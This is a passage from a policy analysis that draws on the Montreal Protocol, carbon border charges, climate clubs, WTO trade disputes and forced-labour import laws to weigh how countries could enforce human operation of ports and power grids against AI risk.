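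The original text of *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, also has an exemption. Members may keep importing from an outsider if their annual meeting finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has supplied data to prove it. The penalty therefore falls on countries that keep using the chemicals, and a country that complies without ratifying can avoid it. A similar exemption in an automation treaty would help a government that was willing to keep its human operators but couldn't get the treaty through its parliament.

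### Goods made with the chemicals

Article 4(4) gave members five years to decide whether they could also ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. The potential list was very long, from electronics to flash-frozen food. A circuit board cleaned with CFCs looks the same as one cleaned with water.

The treaty's panel of technical and economic experts studied the question in 1993. UNEP's *Report of the Ninth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1993) lists the reasons for rejecting a ban. Many of the goods contained no trace of the chemicals. Others contained traces that laboratories could detect only with great difficulty, and using such tests would raise many administrative and legal problems. The chemicals might be phased out before the tests were ready. Almost every country capable of exporting such goods had already joined the treaty. According to the OECD, the panel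 judged that the cost of detecting such tiny amounts would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer.

Members accepted this in Bangkok that November. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they called a ban "not feasible" at this stage and asked the panel to review the question regularly. When they tightened controls on the pesticide methyl bromide in 1997, they didn't even ask for a study of goods made with it, because nobody could reliably tell whether a farmer or shipper had used it.

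Testing a chemical does not always show how it was made or obtained. Members heard at their 1993 meeting that recycled halon could be chemically indistinguishable from new halon, although the treaty limited only new halon. Smugglers later used the same loophole to sell new CFCs as recycled ones. By 1997 illegal trade had reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year, and members agreed to track shipments by requiring a licence for every import and export, since laboratory tests could not reliably identify the illegal ones.

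The first two of the panel's reasons apply fully to a human-operation rule, because an automated crane leaves no trace on a container either. Customs officers could still identify containers loaded at automated ports by checking the port named in the shipping documents against a list. Tracing an aluminium part back to a smelter whose electricity came from an automated grid would be much harder.

The other two reasons are more discouraging. Members could drop the ban because they had nearly finished phasing out the chemicals and because nearly every exporter was a member. A human-operation rule would have no end date, and its founders would probably face large exporters outside the club, so they might need such a ban.

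### How the outsiders came in

Few developing countries joined at first. They used little of the chemicals but expected to use much more as people bought refrigerators. They also saw little reason to pay to fix a problem that rich countries had caused. The treaty gave those with low consumption per head an extra ten years to comply, but very few apart from Mexico accepted.

India and China said they would join only if they received enough money. In London in 1990, members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying with the treaty. Rich countries pledged $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China, and $510 million for the following three years. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves projects, and a proposal put to a vote needs a two-thirds majority of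 each group. Membership then rose quickly, to 163 countries by 1997. The 24 states still outside had about 120 million people in total, and none was a large producer or user of the chemicals. Membership became universal in 2009, when Timor-Leste ratified.

The grace period allowed consumption of CFCs and halons to grow in some countries. Between 1986 and 1994 it nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India, while it fell by 88% in the European Union.

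South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the best evidence that the trade ban brought countries in. Its CFC production had risen from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient outside the treaty. Early estimates also put its costs of switching away from CFCs well above what the fund was likely to pay. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and Article 4 threatened its access to American and European buyers. Much of that threat would have come from a possible ban on goods made with CFCs, which members didn't reject until 1993. The prospect of that ban may therefore have helped to bring Korea in, even though nobody knew how to enforce it.

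The fund and the trade ban could also work together where neither was enough alone. Suppose switching away from CFCs costs a country $100 million, and the effect of its own cuts on the ozone layer is worth $20 million to it. The fund offers $60 million, and the trade ban would cost the country $50 million if it stayed out.

| | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Trade ban only | −$80 million | −$50 million |
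| Fund only | −$20 million | $0 |
| Both | −$20 million | −$50 million |

The country joins only when both the payments and the trade threat apply. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, adds that the payments made the agreement fair because they left developing countries no worse off for joining. He also considers the trade threat legitimate because every member had a say in the process that produced it.

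A fund for human operators would be harder to sustain than the ozone fund, which mostly paid for one-time changes at factories, such as converting a foam production line. Operators need wages every year. If converting a factory costs $2 million and a port's operators cost $2 million a year, ten years of wages at one port will cost as much as converting ten factories, and the port will still need to pay its operators after that.

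### Why did the treaty work?

Barrett gives most of the credit to the trade restrictions. Outsiders believed members would impose them, because members wanted to prevent leakage anyway. He writes that members never had to do so. This is roughly true of the major economies, but the import ban took effect in 1990, when most developing countries had not yet joined. By the time the ban on refrigerators and other products started, most countries that exported them had joined.

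Barrett also credits an implicit threat to restrict trade with Russia, which was failing to meet its limits in the mid-1990s. The OECD reported that Russia restricted its exports of the chemicals from July 1996, but it still expected Russia to break its limits in 1997, and members were recommending international aid. The threat may have helped, but Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000 with help from foreign donors, who had agreed to pay for the closures.

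A rival explanation is that the United States would have acted anyway. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the value of the treaty's limits to the country, most of which would come from fewer deaths from skin cancer.

| Estimate for the United States, in 1985 dollars | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| All members follow the treaty | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Only the United States cuts | $21 billion | $1,363 billion |

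The benefits are spread over more than a century and depend heavily on the value given to each life saved. But even if the agency had overstated them tenfold, the benefits of acting alone would still have been more than six times the cost. The United States was therefore like the states in the earlier example whose operators mainly protect themselves. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that other countries' early cuts were also consistent with self-interest, since many went beyond what the treaty then required.

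Substitutes also turned out to be much cheaper than industry had predicted. American companies had warned that CFCs were indispensable, and $128 billion of installed American equipment relied on them. But some firms saved money by switching. Texas Instruments saved over $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. In 1989 the chemical company DuPont expected alternatives unrelated to CFCs to replace about a third of CFC use by 2000, and four years later it raised that estimate to about half.

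It helped the Montreal Protocol that only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter. Barrett notes that these companies were also the best placed to make many of the substitutes, so they gained a new market when the treaty closed the old one. In October 1986, a year before the treaty, DuPont had announced that it could sell alternatives within about five years given the right incentives.

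That condition makes it hard to treat cheap substitutes as a separate explanation. Companies had little reason to replace a cheap product they could keep selling. Once they expected governments to ban it, they developed substitutes, and each new substitute made it easier for governments to agree on the next adjustment. Barrett regards this feedback as one of the treaty's main strengths.

The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the different measures, but the timing suggests that different ones mattered for different countries. The United States had enough reason to act alone, India and China refused to join until they were offered money, and Korea had exports to protect. Once those countries had joined, staying out meant losing nearly every supplier. The trade ban was probably most important for the countries still outside at that point and for exporters like Korea. It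 would have achieved much less if the largest users had also needed to be forced to join.

Universal membership also means that a ban on trade with outsiders applies to no one, so it can't deter members from cheating unless they agree to treat a cheat as an outsider. This problem arose when factories in China made chemicals that the protocol had banned.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

China, like other developing countries, had to end CFC production by 2010, and its government reported that it had. CFC-11, used mainly to blow insulating foam, stays in the air for about fifty years. With no emissions, its concentration would fall by about 2% a year. Old foam and refrigerators still leak some, which slows the decline, and scientists can estimate total emissions from the size of the slowdown.

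In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. Annual emissions had apparently risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production. Differences between measuring stations suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

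The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was roughly half of the global rise. There were too few monitoring stations in the rest of the world to locate the remainder.

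China's government inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019, emissions both globally and from eastern China had fallen back to about their levels before the rise. No member imposed a trade penalty. Exposure was enough, perhaps because private firms did the cheating and China's government gained little from protecting them. Still, the cheating went unnoticed for about five years, and it was atmospheric measurements that revealed it after official reports had missed it.

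### Where human operators differ

The ozone treaty required companies to replace an old technology with a new one that competitors soon wanted for its own sake, whereas a human-operation rule would require them to keep the old one. Makers of automated cranes have no equivalent of DuPont's replacement chemicals to sell. The closest substitute might be equipment that lets each operator do more, such as a crane that handles routine movements but needs a person for every difficult one. Its makers would have a commercial reason to support the rule, but also to keep reducing what the person does.

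Complying with the ozone treaty became cheaper as substitutes improved, whereas keeping human operators will become more expensive as AI improves. In the ten-state example with the trade ban, every state remains a member when operators cost each state 3.5 units, but not once they cost more than 5.5. Members would therefore have to keep increasing the penalty on outsiders as AI improves, while the ozone ban only had to last until factories had switched to substitutes.

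If a government replaced its control-room staff with software and reported that they were still there, the grid would look the same from another country. People who work at a site can reveal what happens there, so the foam manufacturers' admissions are a more useful precedent here than the air samples, although automation also removes the people who might talk.

Some cheating on the Montreal Protocol does little harm, because a few thousand extra tonnes of CFC-11 delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The same may not be true of a treaty meant to keep AI dependent on people, since five years of undetected automation in one country could defeat its purpose even if every other member complied.

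## Carbon border charges and climate clubs

The Montreal Protocol's members could stop trading a few chemicals with outsiders at little cost to themselves. A similar ban for carbon dioxide would stop most trade, because making almost anything releases some. The economist William Nordhaus therefore proposed a milder penalty, a small tariff on all imports from outsiders. The European Union chose a narrower penalty, and since January 2026 it has charged for the carbon dioxide released in making certain imports, including steel and electricity.

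### A small tariff on everything

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions, such as $25 a tonne. Each member can impose this price through a tax or tradable permits. Members also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted to make them.

Nordhaus preferred a uniform tariff because a country outside the club harms others through all its emissions, and its exports account for only some of them. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A uniform tariff can also give members a reason to carry out their threat. The trade bans in Barrett's models hurt the countries that impose them, whereas a large economy can gain from a small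 tariff because foreign sellers absorb part of it by cutting their prices.

Nordhaus tested the plan on a model of the world economy with 15 regions, each of which joins only if joining makes it better off. He tried four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%.

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
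| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

Full membership at a carbon price of $25 would cut emissions by 18%, and at $100 by 72%, but even a 10% tariff doesn't bring every region in at $100. The tariff costs an outsider the same whatever the carbon price is, while the cost of joining rises steeply with the price. At mid-range tariffs, so few regions join at a target of $100 that the average carbon price worldwide is lower than with a target of $50. A club that required human operators would face the same difficulty as AI improved, because its members would forgo larger savings from automation.

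Nordhaus also works through the American decision on whether to join if all the other rich countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 and the tariff is 4%.

| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars a year | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Benefit from less warming | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of the tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

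The United States would gain $44.1 billion by joining a climate club that imposes tariffs on non-members, but would be $8.2 billion better off staying out of a club without tariffs. Most of the gain comes from taxing the countries that are still outside, so members profit from the states they are supposed to recruit.

### Would outsiders retaliate?

The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs. In the American example, joining would still be better unless retaliation turned the $36.7 billion gain into a loss of more than $7.4 billion. That margin would shrink if the United States could also retaliate as an outsider and recover some of its $15.6 billion loss.

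Nordhaus wants governments to change trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, which would be extremely hard. The tariff would conflict with two basic rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which require members to treat all other members equally and to keep tariffs within agreed limits. An amendment to either rule takes effect only when every member has accepted it, including those that would pay the tariff. Barrett and Dannenberg, as described earlier, also doubt that outsiders would keep a promise not to retaliate.

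Europe has already backed down once. In 2012 it began requiring foreign airlines to hold emission permits for flights to and from its airports. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the United States passed a law letting its government forbid American airlines from complying. That November the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for flights to and from countries outside Europe.

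Nordhaus warns that a club could damage the open trading system, and says governments should adopt one only if the climate benefits justify that danger. He also leaves out the case where emissions above some threshold bring catastrophe. He suggests that in that case a club might survive one member leaving, but not several countries moving in and out. That case is relevant to a club that requires human operators in critical infrastructure if a few automated countries are enough to sustain a hostile AI.

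### How the European charge works

European power stations and factories must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Industries that compete with foreign producers have received many of these allowances free, to discourage them from moving abroad. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is meant to replace the free allowances, which the EU is phasing out between 2026 and 2034. It is a border adjustment, unlike Nordhaus's uniform tariff.

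The charge covers aluminium, cement, electricity, iron and steel, hydrogen and fertilisers (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). Firms that import less than 50 tonnes of these goods a year are exempt, though the exemption doesn't apply to electricity or hydrogen.

The importer needs to know the emissions embedded in each shipment. For steel, the mill adds the emissions from making the product to those from purchased materials such as pig iron, then divides the total by its output. An accredited verifier checks the figures, normally after visiting the plant. The European Commission (2026) published guidance for verifiers in August.

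If the importer has no verified figures, it uses a default value, which the Commission sets for each product and country and then raises by a margin. For most goods the margin is 10% in 2026 and will reach 30% in 2028. A mill whose emissions are below its country's default value therefore has a good reason to let the verifier inspect it.

Electricity works differently because nobody can tell which power station supplied the current in a cable. Importers normally use a default emissions figure for the exporting country and can claim lower emissions only under strict conditions, such as having a contract with a particular power station. The charge also covers emissions from generating the power used to make cement and fertilisers, but so far it leaves out those from generating the power used to make steel and aluminium.

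The importer then buys one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide it has to cover. The price is the average auction price of European allowances, calculated for each quarter in 2026 and each week from 2027. It was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*, and €82.32 in the third, according to Crane (2026) in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*. Importers have been incurring this charge since January 2026, but none has paid it yet. Certificates don't go on sale until 1 February 2027, according to Silva (2026) in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*.

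### One tonne of steel

Suppose an importer brought in a tonne of steel in the third quarter of 2026, and the mill emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide to make it. European mills still get most of their allowances free, so the importer also gets a deduction. It equals a benchmark, the emissions of an efficient European mill, multiplied by the share of free allowances that remains, which is 97.5% in 2026. If the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes, the charge is

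$$(2 - 0.975 \times 1.4) \times €82.32 \approx €52.$$

If the steel sells for €650, the charge adds 8%. The importer can also deduct any carbon price the mill paid at home. The table shows the charge under other assumptions, with the benchmark and certificate price unchanged.

| Case | Charge per tonne of steel |
|---|---|
| Verified emissions of 2 tonnes | €52 |
| The same, after the mill paid €20 in carbon tax at home | €32 |
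| No verified figures, and a default of 2.5 tonnes plus 10% | €114 |
| Verified emissions of 2 tonnes, once free allowances end in 2034 | €165 |

Verification is worth €62 a tonne to this importer, which would probably buy from another mill if this one refused to let a verifier in. This lets the European Union get information from factories that its own officials have no right to enter.

### Has it spread carbon pricing?

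A government whose exporters face the charge can impose its own carbon price and keep the money. If a country sells Europe a million tonnes a year of the steel in the example, €52 million a year goes to the European side, and a domestic carbon price could keep much of that at home.

Turkey is probably the best example. It is the second-largest exporter of the covered goods to Europe by tonnage, according to Oral (2026), *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*. Its parliament passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system, which Crane lists among the factors that will determine what Turkish exporters pay. But Turkey had been preparing for emissions trading for years, so the charge may have sped up the decision rather than caused it.

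Britain will introduce its own border charge in 2027. *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026) reports that the government's illustrative rates imply a much lower cost than the European charge. Britain and the European Union also agreed in 2025 to work towards linking their carbon markets, which would exempt their trade with each other from the border charges.

The European charge had less influence on carbon pricing elsewhere. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it was already planning to add more industries when the market opened in 2021, and it sells only a small share of its steel to Europe. India and Brazil have also been building carbon markets. The charge strengthened the case for these markets, but both countries had climate targets to meet anyway.

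Nobody can yet measure how much leakage the charge prevents. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies of carbon prices that only some countries adopt. Without a border charge, emissions elsewhere rose by an average of 14% of what those countries cut, compared with 6% when there was one. Border charges therefore seem to reduce leakage, at least in models, but they do less for global emissions. The Asian Development Bank estimated in 2024 that the European charge would cut global emissions by less than 0.2%, relative to a €100 carbon price in Europe with no border charge.

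Exporters can also respond by sending Europe their cleanest steel and selling the rest elsewhere. This lowers the charge without changing how anyone makes steel.

### India, China and Washington

Brazil, South Africa, India and China have jointly called carbon border taxes "discriminatory", according to S&P Global. Its analysts consider Brazil, Canada, South Africa and Turkey the most exposed exporters. Poorer countries argue that rich ones released most of the carbon dioxide now in the air and shouldn't collect money from countries that industrialised later. The European charge has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's fund or grace period for developing countries, and it applies the same certificate price to Indian and Canadian steel.

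In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union promised to work on "additional flexibilities" in its carbon border charge, mentioning American concerns about small and medium-sized firms. This fell well short of an exemption, and American complaints have continued. In October 2026 the United States was investigating the charge as a possible trade barrier, according to Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026). Any special treatment for American goods would make it harder for the EU to defend the charge at the WTO, where Russia has challenged it.

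### Russia's case

Russia opened the case in May 2025 by asking for consultations, which the European Union refused. When Russia asked for a panel of judges in July 2026, the Union blocked the request. The Union said that Russia can't expect to rely on WTO rules for better access to European markets while it wages war on Ukraine (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026).

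On 25 September the WTO automatically set up a dispute panel on the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM), because Russia had asked a second time and a government can block a panel only once (dpa-AFX, *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln*, 2026). The EU will answer the panel but won't deal with Russia directly (EUROMETAL, *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request*, 2026). Thailand and 17 other countries and economies have reserved the right to take part as third parties (bangkokbiznews, *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’*, 2026).

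Part of the case concerns the free allowances, which an industry qualifies for partly because of how much it trades. Garg (2026) explains in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* that Russia sees this as an illegal export subsidy, since exports count towards the total. But imports count too, so an industry could qualify without exporting anything.

A ruling could take years, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, and might settle little. The WTO's appeals body has not functioned since December 2019, so the losing side could leave the case unresolved by appealing. The European Union also says it has suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia. The panel's reasoning may matter more to the other countries taking part, which could bring cases of their own.

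### Charging for missing crane operators

An automation border charge would require importers to pay whatever the exporter saved by replacing its human operators. In the two-port example, the charge was $10 a container, which might represent 12 minutes of an operator's time at $50 an hour.

The calculation depends on estimating how many hours Port B would have used if it had not automated, and no auditor can check that figure. The carbon charge is based on emissions that actually occurred. A tonne of carbon in fuel produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it burns, in any country, so an auditor can check the emissions against fuel bills.

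If regulators set a standard, such as 0.2 hours per container, the charge could penalise a port for becoming more efficient, which a carbon charge rewards a mill for doing. Suppose Port B buys a crane that lifts two containers at once and keeps a human operator in full control. It now uses 0.1 hours per container and owes $5, although it has automated nothing.

A charge that matches what a port saves by automating would be smaller where wages are lower, even though the loss of human control is just as great. If automating saves $1 a container at a port whose operators earn $5 an hour, and $10 at a port with higher wages, the matching charges are $1 and $10. Charging both ports $10 would take ten times what the low-wage port saved, and its government could fairly call that a tax on its low wages. The carbon charge avoids this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever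 emits it.

Hours are also a poor measure of what the rule is meant to achieve. A port where forty people approve whatever the software proposes would owe less than one where ten people can run the cranes by hand. Nor can staffing be traded between sites the way carbon dioxide emissions can. A cut at one factory makes up for an increase at another, but extra staff at one port don't make up for an empty control room at the next.

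For electricity, the charge would be too small to matter. In the earlier example, a country saved $60 million a year by understaffing its grid control rooms. If it generates 200 million megawatt-hours a year, it saves 30 cents on each. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, so a charge equal to the saving would be $4.50 on metal that might sell for $3,000. If the country exports a tenth of its electricity, directly or in its goods, the charge offsets $6 million of the saving and the country keeps the other $54 million.

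### Testing the country instead

Nordhaus's uniform tariff would work better here. Suppose the same country sells $50 billion of goods a year to club members, who put a 1% tariff on all of them. Even if exporters absorb only a fifth of the tariff by cutting their prices, they lose $100 million a year, more than the country saved on its control rooms. Customs officers would need only a list of members to apply the tariff and wouldn't have to trace any electricity.

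The club would still have to decide which countries belong on the list, and inspectors could use two tests. In the first, the operators on duty would run the site with the software switched off. A port that normally moves 100 containers an hour might have to manage at least 50. This shows whether people could do without the AI, but a port could pass and still run well with nobody there. In the second test, the operators would step away with the software on, and inspectors would check whether the cranes stop. For a grid, inspectors would have to use a simulator or a small section of the network, since testing the whole grid could cause a blackout.

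The tests would give a club something it could measure, though the threshold of 50 containers would be a political choice. No one knows how much human control is enough, whereas climate scientists can at least estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

The club could adapt the European default values by treating any country that refused inspection as fully automated until it showed otherwise. Testing a whole country would also stop it from sending its exports through one well-staffed port while automating the others, as steelmakers can send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

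A border charge on automation should probably not copy the credit in carbon border charges for prices paid abroad. The credit makes sense for carbon because a price on emissions tends to reduce them wherever a government imposes it. But suppose Port B's government taxed the port $10 for each container it moved without an operator, then returned the money as a grant for new equipment. The credit would reduce Port A's charge to zero, and the cranes at B would still have no operators.

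## Certifying how imported goods were produced

Customs officers can measure an imported bolt's thread and test its steel, but they won't learn whether anyone was working in the factory that made it, or in the control room of the grid that powered the factory. The Montreal Protocol's members dropped their planned ban on goods produced using CFCs for much the same reason. A country that wanted to refuse goods from unstaffed infrastructure would need certificates from people it trusted abroad, and a defence if the exporting country complained to the WTO.

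### When two bolts are "like"

WTO members promise to treat "like" products from all other members equally, and not to favour their own products over like imports. Regulating for Globalization's *Fighting Climate Change* (2021) explains that these promises also cover rules that discriminate only in practice. A separate rule forbids most import bans and quotas.

Trade judges decide whether products are "like" by comparing their physical properties, uses and tariff codes, and how customers see them. The two bolts are almost certainly like products. The conventional view is therefore that a trade measure based on how a product was made breaks WTO rules when the process leaves no trace in the product, unless one of the treaty's exceptions covers the measure. The law professors Howse and Regan dispute this view, pointing out that it goes back to two rulings on tuna that never became binding. If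 they are right, a country could refuse bolts from unstaffed factories without relying on an exception, as long as it held its own factories to the same rule.

### Tuna, shrimp and seals

In 1991 a panel of trade judges ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna. Mexican boats used nets that also killed dolphins, but the panel held that the United States couldn't use the fishing method as grounds for refusing the tuna. A second panel reached the same result in 1994, but governments adopted neither ruling.

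The United States had more success with a label. Sellers could call tuna "dolphin-safe" only if it met American conditions, but other tuna could still enter the country. The WTO's appeals body at first found the label unfair to Mexico, because the conditions were stricter for Mexico's fishing grounds than for other oceans. The United States then tightened the conditions elsewhere and won the dispute in December 2018, after more than ten years, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *United States Secures Final Win in Tuna / Dolphin-Safe Labeling Dispute with Mexico* (2018). A label would probably do little to support a rule requiring human operation of infrastructure, since few buyers of bolts would pay extra for ones made with electricity from a human-operated grid.

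The best precedent for a ban is the United States' refusal of shrimp from countries that didn't make their boats use a turtle excluder device, a trapdoor that lets sea turtles escape from the net. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. According to the WTO's *US – Shrimp* (2021), the appeals body accepted in 1998 that the ban related to conserving an exhaustible natural resource, one of the permitted exceptions, but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials had demanded foreign programmes "essentially the same" as their own. They had also given Caribbean countries more money and time to adapt, the WTO notes, and had turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the device.

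The United States kept the ban but began to let countries qualify if their rules were "comparable in effectiveness" to the American ones and credibly enforced. American officials also made a serious effort to negotiate a treaty on turtles. In 2001 the appeals body rejected Malaysia's challenge to the revised ban. It held that the United States had to try to reach an agreement but didn't have to succeed.

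In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the European Union's ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals. The WTO's *EC – Seal Products* (2021) records that the ban still broke WTO rules, partly because an exception for Inuit hunts gave products from Greenland better access than products from Canada and Norway. The Union kept the ban and narrowed its exceptions.

In the shrimp and seal cases, the judges accepted the purpose of the import restrictions but objected to uneven treatment. A government that refused goods from automated foreign ports while exempting its own new automated terminal would very probably lose a similar case.

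### Which exception would fit?

Protecting human life or health is the most natural defence for a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. The importing country would have to show that the rule was necessary, meaning that it contributed to the goal and that no milder measure would work as well. It couldn't point to lives already saved, but the defence might still succeed, because the WTO's appeals body accepted in 2007, in a case about Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, that some health measures take years to show results. An exporting country would suggest alternatives, such as security tests for control software, and the judges would have to decide whether those would work as well as the rule.

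A defence based on public morals would avoid much of this argument about risk. The importing country could use polls and parliamentary debates to show that its people think it wrong to leave power stations and ports to machines. An exporter would reply that the same people willingly buy goods from automated warehouses.

Governments might prefer to invoke the treaty's national security exception, which gives each state a lot of room to judge what its security requires. But for most goods the exception applies only in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges can check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 panels rejected the American claim that steel tariffs qualified. A permanent precaution against a future AI probably wouldn't qualify either, because it doesn't respond to a crisis between states.

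Members of the World Trade Organization can waive its rules, as they did in 2003 for trade restrictions on uncertified diamonds. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, but in practice they decide by consensus, so any large exporter with automated ports could block one.

### Appealing to an empty court

The appeals body still has no judges, so a government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It argues that the body had created obligations that members never accepted. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States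 had nonetheless appealed to the body in February, in a case about its own clean-energy tax credits.

The United States could therefore ban bolts from unstaffed factories, lose the case, appeal and keep the ban. The European Union has less room to do this because it belongs to a group of around 60 members that have set up their own appeals arrangement, which IDOS's *After Yaoundé* describes. China also belongs to the group, so a Chinese complaint against a European ban could end in a binding ruling.

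The lack of an appeals body makes it legally safer to start a club but also makes retaliation more likely. An exporting country that can't get a final ruling has less reason to wait for one before imposing tariffs of its own. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the bloc to retaliate when an opponent blocks a case by appealing.

### Who has to prove what

Governments already restrict imports because of forced labour, violations of union rights and war financing, none of which customs officers can see in the product. The four main systems differ mostly in who has to produce the evidence.

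| System | Who has to prove what | Who inspects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on Xinjiang | The importer, that the goods involved no forced labour or that the law doesn't apply | US customs, mostly from documents | Refusal of the shipment |
| EU forced labour regulation | The authority, that someone used forced labour | The European Commission abroad, national authorities at home | A ban on sale and export |
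| US-Mexico factory complaints | The complaining government, that workers lack union rights | Both governments, then a panel of experts | Loss of tariff benefits, penalties, refusal of repeat offenders' goods |
| Kimberley diamond certificates | The exporting government certifies its own stones | The exporting government, with visits from others | No trade without a certificate |

The American law, in force since June 2022, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region of western China, was made with forced labour. An importer can overcome this presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence", according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics*. Such evidence is very hard to collect because independent auditors can't work freely in the region. Importers have a better chance if they show that their goods contain nothing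 from Xinjiang. Goods from other countries aren't exempt if any of their materials came from there, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing*.

By early 2026 American customs had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth $3.81 billion, including about 7,325 that it stopped in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026). Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), counts 17,651 shipments detained between the start of that fiscal year and April 2026, worth only $295 million, of which 10,959 were denied entry. The two sets of figures are inconsistent, with an average shipment worth about $212,000 in the first and $17,000 in the second, which may include many small consignments.

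Companies can evade the law by mixing materials or hiding where they came from. Some manufacturers also keep a Xinjiang-free production line for American customers and sell their other goods elsewhere. In 2024 two testing companies reported traces of Xinjiang cotton in about a fifth of the retail samples they checked. Cotton can be tested this way because its chemistry reflects where it grew, but testing a bolt would not show how the factory that made it was staffed.

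The European Union's ban on goods made with forced labour at any stage of the supply chain applies from 14 December 2027, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Forced Labour Regulation Guidelines* (2026). There are no cases yet, so nobody knows how companies will try to evade the ban. The authority has to prove its case, but according to Mondaq, it can take a company's refusal to cooperate into account. The Commission can inspect a factory abroad only if the company agrees and the local government doesn't object.

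Who carries the burden of proof matters most when inspectors cannot enter the exporting country. Suppose such a country sends 1,000 shipments, 300 of them from properly staffed plants, and no one can show which. A presumption like the American one would keep out all 1,000, including the 300 that met the standard. If the authority had to prove each violation, all 1,000 would get in unless it treated the refusal to allow inspections as evidence. A human-operation rule would probably work better with a presumption, similar to the default values in the European carbon charge.

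### Complaints about a single factory

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) lets the American government act against one Mexican factory without penalising the whole country. Members of Congress wanted this because they doubted that disputes between governments would protect workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026). This power covers only the right to form unions and bargain collectively.

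Any person or group can complain about a factory, as Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* explains. American officials have 30 days to review the complaint and can then ask Mexico to investigate. Meanwhile, they can stop settling the final duties on the factory's goods, so its customers don't know what they will owe. Most cases end with a plan to fix the problem. If the governments disagree, a panel of labour experts can decide.

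The United States brought 37 cases at 36 facilities between July 2020 and June 2025, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins*. Cases have continued since, and in August 2026 the American government closed one at a Yazaki car-parts plant after the company promised to stay neutral towards unions and respect minority ones, according to USTR's *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026).

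These are real gains for the workers concerned, but Mexico has thousands of export factories. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers told the same review that conditions for the Mexican working class had not changed significantly. A company can also avoid a remedy by closing the plant, as the car-parts maker VU Manufacturing did in 2023 after two cases.

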